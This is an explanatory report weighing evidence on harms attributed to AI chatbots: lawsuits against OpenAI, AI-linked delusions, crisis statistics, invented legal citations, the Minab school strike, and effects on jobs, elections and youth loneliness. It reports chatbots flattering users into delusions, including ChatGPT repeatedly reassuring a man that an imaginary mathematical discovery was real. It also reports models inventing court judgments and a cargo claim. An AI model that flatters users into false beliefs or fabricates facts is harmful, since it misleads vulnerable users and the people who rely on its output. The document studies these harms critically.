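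On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. Florida filed the first such suit in June, accusing OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026).

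OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that nobody had yet proved the allegations in court.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. To win on that claim, they would generally have to prove that OpenAI's statements were deceptive, which is different from proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI's newer protections don't resolve the older cases, since it introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, more than a year after Adam Raine died.

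### Delusions in long conversations

Some of the people suing OpenAI survived but say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. In *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), Allan Brooks, who lives in Ontario, calls what happened to him the "predictable result" of deliberate design choices. According to the New York Times, which read his transcript, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks over three weeks and about 300 hours that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked dozens of times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He finally described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly not real, and he stopped believing in it.

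The transcript is good evidence that ChatGPT supplied much of the false belief and kept it going. It also suggests that a different answer from ChatGPT could have ended the episode sooner, because an answer from another chatbot did end it. The transcript can't show how many people have similar conversations and lose interest.

In *"You're Not Crazy"*, Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate through a chatbot with her brother, who had died three years earlier. Her doctors read the conversations and found that the chatbot had encouraged the idea and assured her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep for more than a day and was taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic. The delusions returned some months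 later, after she had stopped taking the antipsychotic and was again short of sleep.

Pierre and colleagues can't separate the chatbot's effect from those of the stimulant and the lack of sleep. The relapse does little to separate them, because several of the suspected causes returned together. But their report does support the feedback loop that psychiatrists have proposed, in which a chatbot and its user strengthen each other's beliefs.

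Patient records can reveal cases that never reach a newspaper or a court. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by strengthening a delusion. In other notes, patients described chatbots as helpful, for instance as company when they felt lonely.

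Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about 0.07 per cent, but this is not the rate of harm. Doctors record chatbot use only if they ask about it or the patient mentions it, so the search probably missed cases. The study also had no comparison group and no count of how many patients used chatbots. The study does show that clinicians in an ordinary health service are seeing such cases, which a handful of news stories could not establish.

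Even if a study found more breakdowns among heavy users than among other people, the heavy use could be an early symptom. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so someone who chats with a model until four in the morning may already be ill. Researchers would need to know which came first, perhaps by matching the dates of conversations with medical records. Randomised trials such as the one on loneliness avoid this problem but are too small to detect rare breakdowns.

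### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* what percentage of its users show signs of a crisis in any given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Signs in a week's conversations | Share of users | People among 800 million |
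|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added together.

OpenAI warns that its detection system wrongly flags some conversations. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people in a million are planning suicide. A system that detects 90 per cent of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it adds about 1,000 people. The measured rate would be 0.145 per cent, close to OpenAI's figure, but fewer than a third of the people flagged would be planning suicide. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because some people in crisis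 don't mention it to a chatbot.

Even if the estimates are accurate, they are not obviously higher than one would expect. In a large American government survey, 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. The weekly rate would average about 0.03 per cent (1.4 ÷ 52) if each of them was at risk for only one week of the year, and 1.4 per cent if all of them were at risk throughout. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent lies between the two. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers, and because OpenAI's system classifies what users type, whereas survey respondents reported their own plans.

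The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 (0.33 per cent) has schizophrenia, a psychotic illness, and more have bipolar disorder, which can cause mania. OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent is lower, as expected, because most people with these illnesses are not in an emergency in a given week.

These figures do not show whether ChatGPT caused any crisis, because a person may have been suicidal before opening the app and may have opened it for that reason. If the weekly share were twice as high among ChatGPT's users as among other people, the chatbot might be harming people, or people in distress might be drawn to it. Even if the share were half as high, the chatbot could still be harming some users.

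About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore not evidence of an unusual number of deaths. But if ChatGPT raised the risk by 1 per cent, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, a change that national statistics could hardly reveal. It could also prevent a similar number of deaths without anyone noticing.

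OpenAI has better evidence about how ChatGPT responds than about what happens to its users. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 77 to 91 per cent when it updated GPT-5. The remaining 9 per cent can't be applied to the 1.2 million people in the table, because OpenAI chose conversations that its models handled badly and says in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The standards are also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who scored replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, the test shows that a developer can change how its chatbot answers people in crisis, so the design choices at issue in the lawsuits matter however many victims there are.

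### Court cases that never existed

A chatbot's role is much easier to establish when a lawyer cites a judgment that no court ever gave. Lawyers have always misread cases, but before chatbots they rarely invented whole judgments, complete with quotations, by accident.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two American lawyers submitted a document that cited at least six judgments invented by ChatGPT. When the other side couldn't find them, the lawyers produced what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the invented judgments instead of correcting the error.

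Damien Charlotin records such cases in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the unfinished fourth quarter.

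Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) uses the same database to argue that the problem is accelerating, counting 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 compared with 526 in all of 2025. Both descriptions can be correct, because 2026 has been much worse than 2025 but seems to have improved during the year.

Part of the improvement may not be real, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. His total was 1,455 on 17 May and rose by 879 in the next six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of these additions were decided after 17 May, and the rest are older. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Courts also take time to rule on a faulty document, so the figures lag behind what lawyers are doing.

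Better models are still a plausible reason for the decline, and Charlotin himself considers them the main one. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis in which researchers repeated old tests on 20 models and found that the newest almost never cited academic works that don't exist. The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in American cases and found that 53 per cent were invented citations and 26 per cent were misrepresentations of real judgments. Misrepresentations are harder to count because someone has to read the judgment to detect them, while a quick search exposes an invented citation.

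Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered", and courts in the United States alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year. His count leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. The damage can still be serious for the people involved. About 60 per cent of the American cases involved people without a lawyer, who may lose a claim or have to pay the other side's costs because they trusted a chatbot.

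Judges have made the same mistake. In October 2026 an American appeals court cancelled an order against a Mississippi law on teaching about diversity and moved the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A law clerk had used AI to draft an earlier order in the case. That order cited a judgment that didn't exist, misquoted the law and relied on statements from fictitious people. Judges are the usual check on lawyers' inventions, but when the invention is in the judge's own order, the losing side has to find it and appeal.

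### Medical advice

In a 2025 case report, three doctors in Washington state describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, a chemical once used as a sedative. Three months later he arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and recovered after treatment.

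Doctors confirmed the poisoning by measuring the bromide in his blood, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because they never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, without a specific health warning or a question about why they wanted to know, which makes the man's account believable. But bromide does replace chloride in some cleaning products, so he may have applied a correct answer to the wrong problem, much as participants in the British trial of medical advice often misused the models' answers.

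Nobody maintains a database of medical errors comparable to Charlotin's. A court publishes its reasons when it finds an invented citation, but a patient who follows bad advice may recover without telling anyone or never connect the illness with the chatbot. Doctors don't routinely ask where a patient got an idea. The eight states' allegations about dangerous medical advice may make more cases public, but nobody can yet say whether chatbots prevent more medical mistakes than they cause.

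### The school in Minab

The deadliest event that people have blamed on AI is an American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people were killed, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that another UN document cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote of as many as 180 deaths.

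The strike took place on the first day of the war, when American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and recommends targets. Most of what is publicly known about its role comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

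The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed a military facility in 2026, and Maven recommended the site. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the target.

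Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed. Even if these statements are true, AI may have contributed to the deaths, because software that works as intended can still lead people to check less.

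The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. AI may have added speed at Minab, as Maven reportedly reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 20 of them with outdated records, reviewers who caught 90 per cent of the errors would let two through. If the pace left them time to catch only half, they would let ten through, even if the software had added no errors.

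The language model's role is even less clear. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the public evidence doesn't establish that AI decided on its own to attack the school.

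In November the testing company Vals gave several models satellite images of the area from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The test suggests that showing a model recent images would not have been a dependable way to catch the mistake. It doesn't show that Claude chose the school in February, because the setup was much simpler than a military system.

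Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) calls AI "directly responsible" for deaths in war and gives Minab as the latest example. That claim goes further than the evidence. The same article describes a clearer case of a language model's error, first reported by CNN. In spring 2026 a military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the report falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American aircraft had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials checked the report and cancelled the operation. The chatbot generated the false claim, whereas the error about the school was in a database before Maven used it.

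The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by late November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026) quotes officials who said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Outsiders don't know whether a language model processed the school's record, what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens, or whether they would have approved it without Maven's recommendation. Investigators could answer the first two questions from the system's logs, but the third would remain a matter of judgment.

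## Population statistics on jobs, elections and everyday life

Investigators can search a military system's logs for a language model's part in one air strike, but researchers who want to know why a country employs fewer junior programmers than it did three years ago have to work from employment totals, which many things besides AI affect. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the US Federal Reserve had just raised its main interest rate from near zero to almost 4 per cent in eight months, and technology companies were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic. Any of the three could explain a fall in hiring after that date.

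A trial solves this problem with a comparison group, but chatbots are so widespread that no large country can serve as one. Economists usually compare occupations that AI affects more with occupations that it affects less:

Estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally. It gives the wrong answer if something other than AI hits the exposed occupations harder, as higher interest rates may have hit software companies, or if AI changes the comparison group. In an invented example, 1,000 young people work in each group, and AI leads 100 of them to become electricians instead of programmers. All 2,000 still have jobs, but the groups now number 900 and 1,100, so employment in the exposed group is 18 per cent lower than in the other.

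### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to make this kind of comparison for the United States. They counted an occupation as exposed if language models can do many of its tasks, as in programming and customer service. In the paper's first version (August 2025), they reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to their employers. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline.

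In a revised version from August 2026, which covers millions of workers up to June of that year, Brynjolfsson and colleagues now find that employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Pay has hardly adjusted. The researchers find no sign of widespread job losses.

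The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups, not a count of lost jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by a quarter, employment in the exposed ones could be 19 per cent behind and still slightly higher than at the start.

The best reason to suspect AI is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use it to replace human work. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to assist them. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, and the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or account for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a weaker market for graduates in general. Some of the gap also predates generative AI, and the gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys.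 Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to estimate AI's effect.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) challenged the paper on timing. According to a research review from the American think tank Brookings, they found that job advertisements did fall more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the dates better, and a 2026 paper by Frank and colleagues found much the same. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it. The Federal Reserve began to cut rates in September 2024, but the gap for young workers was still widening almost two years later, so interest rates are unlikely to explain all of it.

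Studies of the entire labour market have found little effect from AI. Writing for Brookings, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab reported that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the jobs at greatest risk should have fallen. Punongbayan, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, cites two updates from June 2026. The Budget Lab still saw no clear relationship between AI use and employment or unemployment in the United States, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

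These results are compatible with a problem for young people. If 3 per cent of all workers were young and in exposed occupations, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would equal less than 0.6 per cent of total employment. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide that, especially if some of those people had found other work. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, but nobody has measured well by how much. There is no good evidence so far that it has caused mass unemployment.

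### Call centres

Customer service is one of the occupations most exposed to chatbots. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by Revelio Labs in October 2026, reports that the world's call centres employ 5.3 per cent fewer people than at the December 2023 peak. The Philippine industry, however, reported in 2026 that it added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

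| | Revelio Labs | Philippine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Who it counts | Call-centre workers worldwide | Full-time workers in contact centres and other outsourced business services |
| Period | December 2023 to 2026 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Change | Down 5.3% | Up from 1.62 million to 1.68 million |
| Who did the counting | A company that sells workforce data | An association of the employers |

Both can be right, because a worldwide total can fall while one country's total rises. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries. Some of that work may have moved to the Philippines, and AI might help it to move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of a barrier. The article compares this with an early AI tool that translated eBay listings and increased exports on the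 site by 17.5 per cent.

In middle-income countries, which include the Philippines, however, Revelio's call-centre numbers used to rise and fall with other office work, but since ChatGPT's launch they have stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. The Philippines may be an exception, or its industry's growth may have come from business services other than answering calls, which the industry also counts. SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI* quotes an industry leader who says the growth counters the idea that AI displaces workers. The figures can't support that, because nobody knows how many people the companies would have hired without AI.

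Revelio's figures can't prove the opposite either, but they do suggest it. Only eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009 were lower than a year earlier, and they are the eight most recent. The comparison with other office work makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers preferring to use an app.

AI can reduce employment without fully replacing any one worker. In a 2025 study that Punongbayan cites, AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour. Resolving the same number of issues would then take about 87 per cent of the staff (1 ÷ 1.15). If lower costs brought in 15 per cent more work, all the staff would still have jobs. In the Philippines, revenue grew by 6.9 per cent in 2025 and employment by about 4 per cent, so revenue per worker rose by roughly 3 per cent, perhaps because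 of AI or higher prices.

The industry expects its employment to grow by only 2.8 per cent in 2026. Growth has already slowed much more in other kinds of outsourcing. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* reports that India's largest IT firms added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025/26 financial year, though thousands of people may have joined and left in that time.

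Among call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed occupation, Revelio found that only 10.8 per cent moved into better-paid fields such as technical support and software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The cause of this harm is less clear.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which almost 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The report cited AI and elections in which nearly three billion people were due to vote. That same month, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won easily, even though supporters had to write in his name.

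Reviews after the 2024 elections found much less than the warnings had suggested. The Alan Turing Institute identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections. After the American presidential election, it found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result, but cautioned that there was too little data to be sure. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the political and social misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections. That figure probably leaves out a lot of AI-written text, because fact-checkers can spot a cloned voice more easily than a paragraph written by a language model.

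Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections from a database kept by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, where a candidate might, for example, have used AI to translate a speech. For the deceptive cases, they estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI and concluded that it would usually have been cheap, so AI had added little marginal risk.

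The most often cited case on the other side is Slovakia. Two days before its parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost to one that had led most polls that year. Some commentators called it the first election a deepfake had swung, but Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case in 2024, argued that the recording mattered less than voters' existing distrust and the politicians who exploited it.

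None of this proves that AI had no effect. An opinion poll with a margin of error of three points can't detect a shift of a tenth of a point, but a shift that small can decide an election, as 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidential election of 2000. The reviews are strong evidence against the prediction that AI would overwhelm elections in 2024, but much weaker evidence on whether it might have changed the result of a very close one.

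By the US midterms of November 2026, models were far better and political campaigns were using AI openly. In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, spoke a sentence that the real Schumer had said to a reporter. Because only the footage was fabricated, it is hard to say how far the video misled anyone.

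The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so fakes probably didn't determine who controls them, though fakes could have mattered in a close local race. To find out, researchers would need to know which voters saw the material and how they would have voted otherwise, and a month is too short to collect that evidence. Most commentary since the election has dealt with AI as a political issue. The newsletter Transformer judged that the issue didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That judgement is about voters' opinions of AI, so it isn't evidence on whether AI-generated material deceived them.

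### The supply of misinformation and the demand for it

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier predicted before the 2024 elections that fears about AI and misinformation would prove overblown. They argued that producing more false stories would add little to their influence, because the internet already held more than anyone could read and most people took little interest in them. The small group who did, often strongly partisan, could find plenty without AI. An earlier study of Twitter during the 2016 American election found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources.

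Simon and colleagues also doubted that better or more personal fakes would matter much. People who want to believe a story don't need a convincing fake, and a message written for one person still has to reach that person. Similarly, the music streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that AI-generated tracks were more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, although it also keeps them out of its recommendations.

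The evidence since 2023 mostly supports them on quantity. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with links to Russia that had started to use a language model. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found its articles as persuasive as before. The study shows that AI increased the supply of propaganda, but not that more people read it. The influence operations that Anthropic uncovered in 2026 had difficulty finding an audience.

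Simon and colleagues' argument about quality has held up less well, because some models in the persuasion experiments were much more persuasive than others. But personalising the arguments made them only slightly more persuasive, as Simon and colleagues would have expected.

Chatbots also weaken the assumption that misinformation mainly reaches people who want it, because people who ask a chatbot a factual question want the truth but may get a false answer. A survey by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that about 13 per cent of eligible British voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election. In the institute's experiments, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the internet. This finding is reassuring about chatbots whose makers want them to be accurate, but it is not evidence about chatbots whose owners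 want to mislead people.

Daniel Schroeder and colleagues raised a further objection in a paper on "AI swarms". They fear that groups of agents could run thousands of believable accounts that agree with one another, making an unpopular opinion look popular. People and recommendation algorithms both respond to popularity, so an operator might be able to create demand for the opinion as well as supply it. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence that such a swarm has changed an election.

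### Loneliness among young people

Most of the evidence on everyday life comes from surveys. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion or friend, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 93 per cent had a close friend they saw in person. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that those who used AI as a friend also felt lonelier.

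The sample is large but may not be representative. Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). Interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face only in Kenya and South Africa. Young people who answer online surveys may use chatbots more than others do.

Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that Gallup found, after adjusting for other factors, that the odds of high loneliness were about 70 per cent higher among those who used AI as a companion. Odds are the number of people who have a problem divided by the number who don't, so the share of people who are very lonely rises by less than 70 per cent. If 25 per cent of the young people who don't use AI this way were very lonely, their odds would be 25 ÷ 75, or 0.33. Odds 70 per cent higher would be 0.57, which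 corresponds to 36 per cent. That difference of 11 people in every 100 would still be substantial.

As with heavy use in the loneliness trial, this link doesn't show whether one causes the other. The researchers say loneliness may lead young people to AI companions, the companions may affect their social lives, or other circumstances may explain both.

Other answers in the survey make it likely that loneliness leads some people to chatbots. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely. Young people with a close friend they know only online were also lonelier than others, according to NDTV's *More Connected, More Lonely?*, but few people would conclude that the friendship caused their loneliness. The same article describes attachment to phones and online life as a possible common cause of loneliness and chatbot use. High loneliness rose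 from 20 per cent among those least attached to 42 per cent among those most attached, and people who are always online have more opportunity to talk to a chatbot.

An American survey of 5,560 school students found a similar pattern. Those who used AI for friendship or emotional support were more likely to have symptoms of anxiety and depression and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who wrote the survey report, suggested in an interview for *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026) that these students may already have been vulnerable.

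The small trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games found no significant difference in social health, but it lasted only three weeks, too short to reveal a harm that builds up over years. Gallup could learn more by surveying the same young people again in 2027. If those who were lonely in 2026 had taken up AI companions, while those who already used them had grown no lonelier, that would suggest that loneliness came first.
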